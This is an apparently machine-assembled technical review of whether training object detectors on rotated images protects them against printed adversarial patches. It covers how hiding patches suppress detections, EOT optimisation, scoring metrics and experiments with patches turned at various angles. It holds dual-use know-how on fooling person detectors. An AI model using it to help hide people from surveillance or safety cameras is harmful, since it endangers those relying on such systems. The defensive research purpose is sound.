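# Rotation augmentation in detector training as a defence against physical adversarial patches

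## What are adversarial patches and rotation augmentation?

An adversarial patch is a bounded, printable pattern that an attacker optimises so that a computer-vision model fails when the pattern appears in the scene. The attacker may wear it on a shirt, stick it to a road sign or leave it on a pavement within view of the camera. Rotation augmentation is an ordinary training technique for such models. The developer rotates the training images and their labels by random angles so that the model also works on objects at angles missing from the original images. Developers mostly do this to improve accuracy on normal images. Whether it also weakens a printed patch is a separate question, which is easy to confuse with related questions because several things can rotate in these experiments, at different times.

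### What a detector returns and how a patch interferes

This report concerns object detectors, which locate and label each object in a picture, whereas an image classifier gives the whole picture one label. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists a detector's outputs for each object as a bounding box defined by four numbers, a category such as "person", and a confidence score. Some detectors, such as the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, produce all of these with a single network. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. Both kinds typically generate many more candidate boxes than there are objects, so the software discards duplicates and drops any box whose confidence falls below a threshold. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020),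 an attack on YOLOv3, the threshold was 0.3, so a person whose best box scored 0.29 would count as undetected.

A hiding patch works by pushing the detector's confidence in every box on a person below the threshold. It doesn't have to make the person look like something else. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often detection fails in this way. They pasted patches onto people in photographs and sorted the failures into omission (no box at all), displacement (a box on neither the person nor the patch) and substitution (a box on the patch). YOLO11s, a small recent detector, failed on 78.3% of the images they scored, with omissions accounting for 72.8 percentage points. Vision-language models, which take a written request and can return coordinates, can fail quite differently. Qwen3-VL-2B, which writes its coordinates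 as ordinary text, never omitted the box, and nearly all of its failures were displacements.

Attackers can use patches for goals other than hiding an object. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers both hiding attacks and appearing attacks, in which the patch makes the detector report an object that is not there. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also covers altering attacks, in which the patch makes the detector classify one object as another.

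Adversarial patches began as attacks on classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed a printed sticker next to a banana, and the classifier's answer changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The same pattern worked in many scenes, including ones the attacker had never photographed. Brown and colleagues expected it to be less effective against a detector, which would presumably report a toaster at the sticker and still report everything else. *DPatch* (2018) confirmed that the original patch failed on Faster R-CNN and suggested that this was because the detector classifies about 20,000 regions per image, far too many for one such sticker to dominate. The DPatch attack therefore targeted both the placement of boxes and their classification, though only in digital images. Song and colleagues attacked stop-sign detection in the physical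 world, which *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) counts as the first physical patch attack on a detector.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, showed that a patch can suppress detections across a whole scene without touching any of the objects in it. They printed a patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam feeding YOLOv3. Most detections disappeared, though the effect was weaker on objects farther away. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, call this kind of patch "global" and one that overlaps its target "local". The distinction affects the angle at which the camera sees the patch, because a patch on a shirt turns with the wearer, while a patch on a placard can face the camera directly even when the pedestrian beside it stands in profile.

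In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the detector's architecture and parameters and can compute how each change to the pattern alters the output. A black-box attacker can only query the detector or try a patch made for another model, which may not work. Attackers lose much of their control once the patch is printed. Yuan and Zhang (2026) state in *AdvScene* that the patch stays fixed after deployment, while the camera's path, distance and viewing angle vary with the scene. The defender acts earlier, by choosing how to train the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows of that choice and optimises the patch against the defended model, which is a harder test of any defence.

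Many experiments test patches only digitally, by pasting them into image files. In a printed test, researchers put a real copy in front of a camera, so the printer's colours, the lighting and any creases alter the pattern before it reaches the model. A paper that uses the word "physical" may still have run only digital tests. Liang and colleagues use it in their title, but explain that it describes the threat model; all their patches were digital. Digital and physical tests can give very different results. Schack and colleagues lit a small indoor scene with a coloured lamp, then imitated the same light digitally as closely as they could. With the patch present, YOLOv3's accuracy score was 0.4 under the real lamp and 0.14 under the imitation, so the digital test made the patch look much stronger than it was.

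### How researchers score a patch

A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, usually with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. To calculate average precision, the evaluator ranks all the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, noting at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all object classes. Some evaluators also average over stricter IoU requirements, up to 0.95. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the patch has its intended effect. A successful patch lowers mAP and raises ASR.

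Take four photographs, each of one person. Without a patch the detector returns four correct boxes and no others, which gives an mAP of 1. With the patch it returns the following:

| Photograph | Confidence of the box on the person | Other boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | none |
| 2 | 0.40 | one on the patch, 0.45 |
| 3 | no box | none |
| 4 | no box | none |

The same patch and photographs give different scores depending on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses three of the four people, so the ASR is 75%. At 0.3 it also finds the person in photograph 2, and the ASR drops to 50%. For the mAP, the boxes are ranked by confidence as 0.70 (correct), 0.45 (wrong) and 0.40 (correct). Each correct box adds a quarter to the recall, at precisions of 1 and 2/3, so the area under the precision-recall curve is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3, or about 0.42. If the evaluator had first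 discarded every box below 0.5, the mAP would have been 0.25.

Published results use different confidence thresholds. In its tests with printed patches, *DisPatch* (2025), which uses a generative model to disarm patches, counted an attack as successful if no box on the person had a confidence above 0.9. A person with a box at 0.85 therefore counted as hidden, but would have been detected at the 0.5 threshold that Liang and colleagues used for YOLO11s. Lee and Kolter reported results for their printable patch at several thresholds. On a scale of 100, mAP fell from 55.4 to 13.8 when they kept almost every box, and from 40.9 to 7.2 when they kept only boxes with confidence above 0.5. Their conclusion describes a drop from 55.4 to single digits, but on the full validation set this patch reached single digits only at the stricter threshold, where mAP started at 40.9.

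Any square stuck on a person also covers part of that person. Suppose that a plain grey square also makes the detector lose the person in photograph 4. We then can't tell from that photograph whether the pattern had any effect. Liang and colleagues leave such images out and call the result conditional ASR. In the example, at a threshold of 0.5, it is two out of three, or 67%. The control matters particularly for rotation augmentation, because training that only made a detector better at finding half-covered people would lower the plain ASR without weakening the pattern.

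### What the attacker optimises

Lee and Kolter express the attacker's aim in a general form, which Schack and colleagues repeat for both local and global patches:

$$\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\ t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[J\big(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here δ is the patch, x is an image and y is its correct labels. The transformation t is a random change to the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, and A places the changed patch in the image. The detector is h, with parameters θ, and the loss J grows as the detector's output gets further from the correct labels. The goal is to find the pattern that makes the detector's error, averaged over many images and transformations, as large as possible.

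*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging over transformations, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Earlier adversarial images often stopped working once the camera moved a little. EOT includes this movement in the optimisation by scoring a pattern on its average performance over a range of transformations, so the search favours patterns that work across the whole range over those that work at only one exact angle. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. Tolerating a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance.

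The range of angles used for patches is often small. Wang and colleagues give 15° either way as a typical figure. Lee and Kolter rotated their patch by up to 10° in the plane of the image and tilted it by up to 5°, and Liang and colleagues used rotations of up to 20°. Brown and colleagues advised readers to keep the printed sticker within 20° of upright. These figures all describe what the attacker did to the patch, not how anyone trained a detector.

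### Which thing rotates, and when

Rotations can be described relative to a camera that looks along the z-axis, with the x-axis horizontal and the y-axis vertical. Rotation about z, called roll or in-plane rotation, turns a shape in the image without squashing it. Rotations about y (yaw) and x (pitch) are out-of-plane. They tilt a flat surface away from the camera, so that it looks narrower or shorter, which is called foreshortening. *Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021), a simulated study of patches against a classifier, gives everyday causes of roll and yaw. A car's camera rolls when the car hits a pothole, and a roadside patch appears at a growing yaw as the car drives past it.

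Yaw, pitch and roll mean something different when they describe the camera's own movement. Yuan and Zhang use them for the camera's orientation, and use azimuth, elevation and distance for its position relative to the object. If a camera yaws in this sense, by swivelling on its tripod, a poster on the wall mostly just shifts across the frame. Moving the camera around the poster makes the poster appear tilted.

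People use "rotation" for three different changes to an image of a man wearing a patch on his chest. If the camera rolls by 30°, the whole image turns and the patch keeps its angle on his body. If he pins the patch on crookedly by 30°, only the patch turns in the image. If he turns towards profile, his chest tilts out of the image plane, so the patch narrows and his outline changes. Schack and colleagues turned their printed global patch about each axis in front of a fixed scene, so their results concern a patch that turns or tilts relative to the objects around it. Lennon and colleagues also turned a patch inside an otherwise unrotated image. Ordinary rotation augmentation reproduces only the first change, where the whole image turns, which neither experiment tested.

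Who applies the rotation matters just as much. An attacker can rotate the patch randomly while optimising it, as in EOT. This patch-side rotation is meant to make the patch work at more angles, not to defend the detector. The terminology can be confusing. Wang and colleagues describe EOT as data augmentation for attacks, and Schack and colleagues write that their global patch "was trained with rotation augmentation", which could be mistaken for a statement about the detector. An operator, by contrast, can rotate each incoming image at test time, before it reaches the detector, without changing the detector's parameters. Zheng and colleagues mention two other ways of altering an image, denoising and scaling, and consider them less effective against patches than against the faint, image-wide perturbations of earlier attacks.

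Rotation augmentation as a defence is neither of these. The developer rotates the training images, and the training changes the detector itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\ r\sim\mathcal{R}}\left[J\big(h_\theta(r(x)),\,r(y)\big)\right]$$

The random rotation r now acts on the whole image and its boxes, and the developer adjusts θ to make the error small. The patch δ does not appear in the expression, so a detector can be trained this way without any adversarial patterns. In patch adversarial training, by contrast, the training images contain patches and carry the correct labels. *Just Rotate it* (2022), for example, used random rotations of up to 15°, 30° and 45° in detector training. It studied a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data. The trigger was rotation itself, so the experiment did not involve patches.

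Some detectors in the patch literature may well have been trained with rotation already. Schack and colleagues state that the developers of each YOLO version used geometric augmentations, including rotation. But they give no angles and did not compare their detectors with copies trained without rotation, so their measurements cannot show what it contributed. In the broadest comparison of defences, Zheng and colleagues tested eleven, most of which try to find and neutralise the patch in the image. They did not test rotation augmentation.

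## How could training on rotated images weaken a patch, and why might it not?

Rotation augmentation does not change the attacker's pattern, so any protection must come from how training on rotated photographs changes the detector's response to images. Training adjusts the detector's parameters θ to minimise the average error over randomly rotated images and their boxes. In the simplest version, the developer chooses a maximum angle a, for example 30°, and the software draws each image's angle φ uniformly between −a and a. The software takes a few images at a time, draws a new angle for each, rotates them, works out the new boxes and adjusts θ slightly to reduce the error on those copies. After many passes, the detector has trained on each photograph at many angles.

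*Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues, 2021) drew its training angles from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15°, so about 95% of them were within 30° of upright. Rotating a rectangular photograph leaves empty corners that the developer has to fill. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) mostly filled them with black. In a side experiment, it used a mirror image instead, and classifiers trained with one filling lost significant accuracy on images with the other. A camera that rolls leaves no empty corners, so some of what a model learns from augmented images may not carry over to real rolls.

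### Redrawing the boxes

A standard detection box has sides parallel to the edges of the image. When a developer rotates the image, the box tilts with it and must be replaced with an upright one. If the dataset includes each object's outline, the developer can rotate the outline and draw the tightest upright box around it. But many detection datasets contain only boxes, and many different shapes fit the same box, so the old box is usually not enough to find the tightest new one.

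The usual solution, which Kalra and colleagues call the largest-box method, is to turn the four corners of the old box and draw an upright box around them. For a box of width w and height h, the new sides are

$$w' = w|\cos\varphi| + h|\sin\varphi|,\qquad h' = w|\sin\varphi| + h|\cos\varphi|$$

The new box always contains the object, but it is usually too large because the method treats the object as if it filled the corners of its old box. For example, rotating a photograph of a ball by 45° doubles the area of the ball's label, although the ball stays the same size. If a person's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, rotating the image by 30° produces a label of about 85 by 107 pixels, more than twice the original area.

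To better estimate the missing outline, Kalra and colleagues generated random shapes that fitted a given box, rotated them, and searched for the shape whose box after rotation had the highest average IoU with those of all the others. The best shape was the ellipse that just fits inside the original box. For the person above, this gives a label of about 61 by 89 pixels. If the person really were elliptical, the largest-box label would have an IoU of only 0.60 with the correct box, which meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.75. The ellipse is still a guess, and it is least certain near 45°, so they also changed the loss to stop correcting a box's position once it is close enough to an uncertain label.

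They trained the detector RetinaNet with each method and tested it on rotated photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset. COCO includes object outlines, which they used to get correct boxes at every angle. The table gives average precision out of 100.

| Relabelling during training | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest box | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Ellipse | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
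| Ellipse and changed loss | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |

Rotation augmentation with largest-box labels can be worse than no augmentation. On upright images of transparent objects in a bin, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.75 was 54.3 without rotation, 28.5 with largest-box labels, and 56.8 with ellipse labels and the changed loss.

None of these images contained a patch, but the result affects how to interpret patch experiments. A detector that draws oversized boxes can fail the IoU requirement with no patch in the scene, and an evaluator who reports only the mAP under attack would attribute that failure to the patch. To compare two detectors fairly, the evaluator also needs to know their scores on clean images and how the developer redrew the boxes.

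### Arguments for and against a benefit

Training on rotated images may weaken a patch by changing which features the detector uses. Most pedestrians in ordinary photographs are upright, so a detector can find many of them using cues such as a head above shoulders or a pair of roughly vertical legs. A patch may work by disrupting those cues or by supplying evidence against them. Rotating the training images makes cues tied to one orientation less predictive of the label, so training shifts weight to other cues. A patch that worked through the old cues would then lose some of its effect. This is plausible, but the training objective doesn't ensure that the replacement cues are harder to disrupt.

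Augmentation may also weaken a patch that was optimised on an unaugmented model, because it changes the parameters the patch was fitted to. The protection depends on how well adversarial patterns transfer between models, and they often transfer well. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey that concentrates on object recognition, note that inputs designed to fool a neural network can also fool kernel methods, a quite different kind of machine learning. Two detectors with the same architecture and the same photographs, one trained with rotation and one without, are far more alike than a neural network and a kernel method. The change in parameters also gives no protection against an attacker who optimises a new patch on the augmented detector.

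The most basic objection is that the training images contain no patches. Rotation augmentation lowers the average error over random angles, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues found a large gap between average and worst-case accuracy even when the attack used the same kinds of changes as the augmentation. They trained image classifiers with and without random rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. They tested the classifiers on randomly rotated and shifted images, and also searched 775 combinations of rotation and shift for each image, counting it as wrong if any combination fooled the classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, augmentation raised accuracy under random changes from 63.4% to 68.6%. Worst-case accuracy barely changed, from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.0% to 66.0%.

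Augmentation worked much better on simpler images. It raised worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 2.8% to 58.9% on the small photographs of CIFAR10. Engstrom and colleagues improved the ImageNet result to 52.8% by trying ten random rotations and shifts of each image and training on whichever gave the largest error. If training on random rotations can leave a classifier this exposed to badly chosen rotations, there is little reason to assume it will protect a detector from a pattern that never appears in training.

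Suppose, though, that augmentation worked perfectly and the detector handled every in-plane rotation. Its output would then satisfy

$$h_\theta(R_\varphi x) = R_\varphi\, h_\theta(x)$$

for every image x and angle φ, where h_θ is the detector and R_φ turns an image or its boxes by φ. Turning the image would turn the boxes and leave their confidence unchanged. This equation links each image to turned copies of itself. A photograph of a person with a patch is not a turned copy of the same photograph without one, so the equation puts no limit on how much the patch can change the output.

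The same equation could even help the attacker. If a patch hides a person in an upright image, it hides that person at every roll of the camera, because the detector treats all the turned images alike. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) makes the equivalent point about classifiers and small pixel changes, which is that an attacker's highest success rate against a perfectly invariant classifier is the same on turned images as on the originals. A detector that handles rotation poorly might detect the patch wearer when the camera rolls, but it might also miss people who wear no patch. This does not apply directly to a patch pinned on crookedly, since turning the patch alone produces a new image rather than a turned copy of the old one.

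### A toy example with four cells

A very small model shows how rotation training could make a patch stronger or weaker. The detector's score is a weighted sum of the values in four cells arranged in a ring, and a quarter-turn moves each value to the next cell. The object puts a value of 1 in cell 1. The attacker can set cell 2 to any value from −1 to 1 and wants the lowest possible score. With weights (1, 2, 0, 0), the score is 1 without a patch and −1 with the strongest patch.

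Averaging the weights over the four quarter-turns gives each cell a weight of 0.75 and makes the score the same at every turn. A linear score stays the same under quarter-turns only when all the weights are equal. The table compares this case with one that starts from the weights (1, −0.5, 0, 0).

| Weights | Score without patch | Score with worst patch | Size of patch weight relative to object weight |
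|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| averaged: 0.75 in every cell | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| averaged: 0.125 in every cell | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, averaging halves the patch's relative strength, from 2 to 1. In the second, averaging doubles it, from 0.5 to 1, so a patch that could previously only halve the score can now reduce it to zero.

The second case also shows why a patch chosen before averaging is a poor test. Before averaging, the weight on cell 2 is negative, so the attacker's best choice is +1. On the averaged weights, that same patch raises the score from 0.125 to 0.25, so it appears to have stopped working, but the attacker only needs to change its sign. Patch size also matters. In the first case, averaging weakens the one-cell patch but raises the relative strength of a patch covering cells 2, 3 and 4 from 2 to 3.

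We can conclude only that either outcome is possible, because real detectors are not linear and training on rotated images is not the same as averaging their weights.

### Rotation training and small pixel changes

Researchers have studied whether training an image classifier to handle rotation makes it more or less robust to small changes spread over the whole image. The attacker may alter every pixel, but only by at most ε, a small amount such as 8/255 of the brightness range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for finding these changes, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error while keeping each change within ε. In adversarial training, the developer trains the classifier on images altered in this way. The experiments below tested classifiers rather than detectors, and none of them used a patch.

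Kamath and colleagues trained a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR10 with and without random rotations of up to 180° either way, and with and without adversarial training. They measured accuracy on unaltered images, on randomly rotated images and under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Rotation | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
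| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial and rotation together | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial first, then rotation | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |

Rotation training alone gave no protection against PGD. The attack also defeated the ordinary model almost every time, so these two rows can't show whether rotation made the model more vulnerable. The last row is more worrying for anyone hoping to add rotation to an existing defence, because retraining an adversarially trained model on rotated images cut its accuracy under attack from 44.9% to zero.

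Kamath and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. When they combined both kinds of training from the start, accuracy under attack fell from 44.9% to 32.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell more steeply, from 80.1% to 54.6%. Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough estimate of the share of correct answers that survived the attack, which was 56% without rotation training and 60% with it. The same calculation for another classifier, ResNet18, using figures from the *Supplementary Material* to *Can we have it all?* (2021), gives 57% and 58% on CIFAR10, and 41% and 38% on CIFAR100, which has more classes. In these comparisons, rotation training mainly made the classifiers less accurate on unaltered images and had no consistent effect on that share.

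An MNIST experiment without adversarial training gives better evidence for the trade-off. As Kamath and colleagues widened the training rotations from none to 180° either way, accuracy on upright digits under a PGD attack fell from around 65% to 20%. They also estimated the smallest change to each image that would alter the classifier's answer, and the average size of that change fell from about 5 to below 4.

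Some of the loss depends on how the developer combines the two kinds of training. Kamath and colleagues tried a schedule that increased the rotation range and ε together in steps. With rotations of up to 120°, then 150°, then 180°, the VGG16 classifier scored 65.0% on unaltered images, 61.4% on rotated ones and 36.0% under attack. All three scores were better than those from training at full strength throughout, but the score under attack was still well below the 44.9% that adversarial training achieved alone. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar pattern, in which the best joint training method did not match models specialised for one kind of attack, except when the attacker combined pixel changes with rotation and shifting.

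Kamath and colleagues also prove that the two goals conflict in a simplified setting. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label with probability p, and a large number d of weak features, each a faint signal in a lot of noise. Rotation shifts the weak features around in a cycle. A classifier that adds up the weak features in the right pattern is at least 97% accurate on unturned inputs, but an attacker can reverse all their signals at once by shifting each one by 4/√d, a tiny amount when d is large. If a classifier's accuracy on rotated inputs is at least 1 − η, its accuracy under attack is at most

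$$1-\frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}$$

With p = 0.6, a classifier that gets 99% of rotated inputs right can score at most 34% under attack. With p = 0.9 the limit is 89%, so the conflict is severe only if the strong feature is fairly unreliable. The proof also assumes an attacker who can change everything slightly. A patch attacker can change only a small area of the image, but can change it completely, so the theorem does not apply to patches.

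Engstrom and colleagues had earlier described robustness to rotation and robustness to pixel changes as "largely orthogonal", or mostly unrelated. On MNIST, their classifier adversarially trained on pixel changes was 72.0% accurate against worst-case rotations, and the ordinary one was 71.0% accurate. On CIFAR10 the figures were 21.0% and 24.7%. Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, found that invariance to rotation fell steadily as they trained against larger pixel changes. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Engstrom and colleagues used the worst angle within 30° and Kamath and colleagues used random angles up to 180°. Both comparisons also measure how training against pixel changes affects robustness to rotation, which is less relevant to rotation augmentation than the reverse effect. In the MNIST experiment with widening rotations, which tested the reverse, training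 on rotations reduced robustness to pixel changes.

A developer could also include rotation in the attacks used for adversarial training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this with classifiers in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*. Transforming the attacks after computing them made no difference to robustness. Training on attacks optimised to survive transformations improved it by 2.5% on MNIST, 3.7% on CIFAR10 and 1.1% on a reduced version of ImageNet. These small gains came from training the model on stronger attacks, which rotation augmentation does not do.

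### Networks with rotation built in

A developer can also build rotation into a network's architecture instead of teaching it through examples. In a rotation-equivariant network, turning the input turns the internal feature maps in a corresponding way. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) compared three such designs with ordinary convolutional networks. Group-equivariant networks (G-CNNs) handle quarter-turns and reflections, harmonic networks (H-Nets) handle arbitrary angles, and oriented response networks use filters that rotate as they scan the image. As in the experiments above, the networks were classifiers and the attacks did not include patches.

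Dumont and colleagues first attacked the networks with rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to three pixels. Each figure below is the share of attacks that changed a correct answer.

| Dataset and equivariant design | Ordinary network | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, G-CNN | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| MNIST, H-Net | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR10, G-CNN | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet, oriented response network | 6.8% | 5.7% |

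Most of the equivariant networks did better, but the H-Net did worse even though its design covers every angle. It was also worse under rotation alone, where 4.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.2% for the ordinary network. Evidently, an architecture's mathematical guarantee about rotation does not determine how well the trained network handles it.

Dumont and colleagues then used two attacks that change pixel values, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. Both fooled the networks almost completely in nearly every case, and equivariance gave no significant protection. The ordinary networks already failed nearly every time, so this test could hardly have detected any harm from equivariance. Kamath and colleagues also used weaker attacks, and found that G-CNNs, like ordinary networks, lost robustness to pixel changes as the range of training rotations widened.

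Another attack, stAdv, bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values. On MNIST it succeeded in 92.6% of attempts against the ordinary network, 80.1% against the G-CNN and 77.7% against the H-Net. On CIFAR10 the rates were almost the same, at 83.4% for the ordinary network and 83.1% for the equivariant one. Equivariance therefore helped mainly against the whole-image rotations and shifts closest to those built into the networks. A printed patch is less like those transformations than any attack Dumont and colleagues tried.

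## How much does turning a printed patch weaken it?

Turning a printed patch usually weakens it against an unchanged detector, but the angle at which it stops working varies widely. Some patches fail before 30°, while others still hide an object at 60°. The experiments in this section test how well a finished patch works at new angles. None compares detectors trained with and without rotated images, but they show at which angles a patch still works and a defence would therefore be needed.

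### Turning only the patch

Schack and colleagues filmed a fixed indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed a global and a local patch on ordinary paper and tested the effect of rotating each one in pitch, yaw and roll.

Schack and colleagues tested the global patch against YOLOv3, placing it beside the objects, where it took up a quarter of the image's width. It kept suppressing detections within about 40° of pitch or yaw in either direction, but lost its effect when rolled by more than 20°. A digitally inserted patch of the same size had the same limits when turned in the image, although its effect was stronger overall. The digital and physical results therefore matched much more closely for changes of angle than for coloured light in the same scene.

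Roll weakened the patch more than tilt did, which is surprising because a flat patch at 40° of yaw looks only 77% as wide as it does head-on. Schack and colleagues generated the patch with Lee and Kolter's method. If they kept its ranges of 10° for roll and 5° for tilt, the finished patch tolerated about twice the roll and about eight times the tilt used in the optimisation. For this patch, at least, the range of angles used in the optimisation was a poor guide to the range at which the patch still worked.

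The local patch targeted YOLOv5 and overlapped one object at a time. It was 7 cm square, or 11 cm for the tennis racket. The table gives the detector's average confidence in each object, so a low number means the patch is working.

| Object (confidence without patch) | Patch turned in | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (0.70) | pitch | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
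| | yaw | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| | roll | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Cup (0.78) | pitch | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| | yaw | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| | roll | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Bottle (0.67) | pitch | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| | yaw | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| | roll | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tennis racket (0.92) | pitch | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
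| | yaw | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| | roll | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Schack and colleagues conclude that the local patch works relatively well up to 30° about every axis. Most of the averages support this, with 20 of the 24 at ±30° below 0.5. The exceptions are the tennis racket under pitch and the person under roll. At ±60°, 15 of the 24 are above 0.5, including seven of the eight for yaw but only three of the eight for roll. Roll therefore weakened the local patch least, although it had weakened the global patch most. The two tests used different attacks, detectors and scores, so we can't tell which of these caused the reversal.

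The direction of the turn mattered too. Pitching the patch by 30° one way left the cup undetected, while pitching it 30° the other way brought the confidence back to 0.43. At 60° of yaw, the confidence was 0.66 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, and at 60° of roll the gap was wider. Schack and colleagues don't explain these differences. Possible causes include the patterns' lack of symmetry, differences in how the light fell on each side, and small errors in placing the patch that exposed different parts of the object. A single figure such as "works up to 30°" leaves out this variation.

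The objects never turned, so the confidence without a patch is a fair reference for every row, but it doesn't account for how much of the object the patch covers. At 60° of yaw, a 7 cm patch looks only 3.5 cm wide and hides less of the cup, which alone might raise confidence. Schack and colleagues checked for the effect of covering the object when they varied the patch's size. They put a patch of random noise in the same place and accepted a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the adversarial pattern. They describe this check only for the size test, so the rotation results don't separate the effect of a weaker pattern from the effect of covering less of the object.

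In one figure, Schack and colleagues compare an upright patch with a turned one. They write in the caption that patch rotation "mitigates its effect", meaning the effect of the patch. A reader could mistake this for evidence about rotation augmentation, but the detector is the same in both images. Both patches are digital, as the labels in the workshop version of the paper show.

Both detectors may have been trained without rotated images, despite Schack and colleagues' general statement about YOLO's developers. Setting the maximum angle to zero switches rotation off, and the published configuration files for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 may do this by default. Unless someone confirms the settings used to train these two models, their results should not count as tests of rotation-trained detectors.

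### Turning the person as well

In tests with clothing, the patch and its wearer turn together. In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) optimised patches against several detectors at once and printed them 30 cm square on the front and back of white cotton T-shirts. They collected 30 images for each plotted angle through a full turn, at a distance of two metres, and ran YOLOv2 on them. The best patch had an attack success rate of 70% when the wearer faced the camera. The rate fell as the wearer turned to the side, then rose again after 90° to a lower peak at 180°, with the wearer's back to the camera.

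Much of the fall near 90° occurs because most of the patch is out of the camera's view, as Tan and colleagues note. A side view of a T-shirt therefore measures the effect of hiding most of the patch as well as tilting it. The sample is also small. An ASR of 70% from 30 images means 21 successes, and even if the images were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

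Tan and colleagues also filmed the T-shirts at two to four metres and at angles from −45° to 45°, taking 160 images for each patch. The same patch hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of the images, from YOLOv3 in 34%, and from a version of Faster R-CNN in 16%. They had not used that version in the optimisation. Changing the detector could evidently matter as much as a moderate change of angle. At eight to ten metres, none of the patches affected YOLOv2.

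In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 6,846 images of volunteers holding a patch against their chests two metres from the camera. The volunteers turned by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, and the patch turned back by the same amount, so that it always faced the camera and only the person's angle changed. The team used four adversarial designs and one ordinary picture, and tested the images on YOLOv2.

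Their new patch had an ASR of 39.5% when the volunteer faced the camera, and it became less effective as the volunteer turned. The patch never tilted, so foreshortening can't explain the loss. A likelier cause is the volunteer's outline, which changes in profile and alters how the patch sits against the body. The new patch did best at the three smaller angles, but two older designs beat it at 90°. The test didn't measure how a tilted patch performs, but it suggests that part of the loss in T-shirt tests comes from the wearer's pose.

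In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (November 2025), Bagley, Meakin and colleagues tried to make such tests easier to repeat. They built patches from superpixels, clusters of neighbouring pixels that share a colour, so that the pattern would survive shrinking and blurring. They displayed the patches on a flat screen instead of printing them, which let them change the pattern without moving anything else. The screen was in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. They tested angles of up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down, and recorded the highest detection score in each frame.

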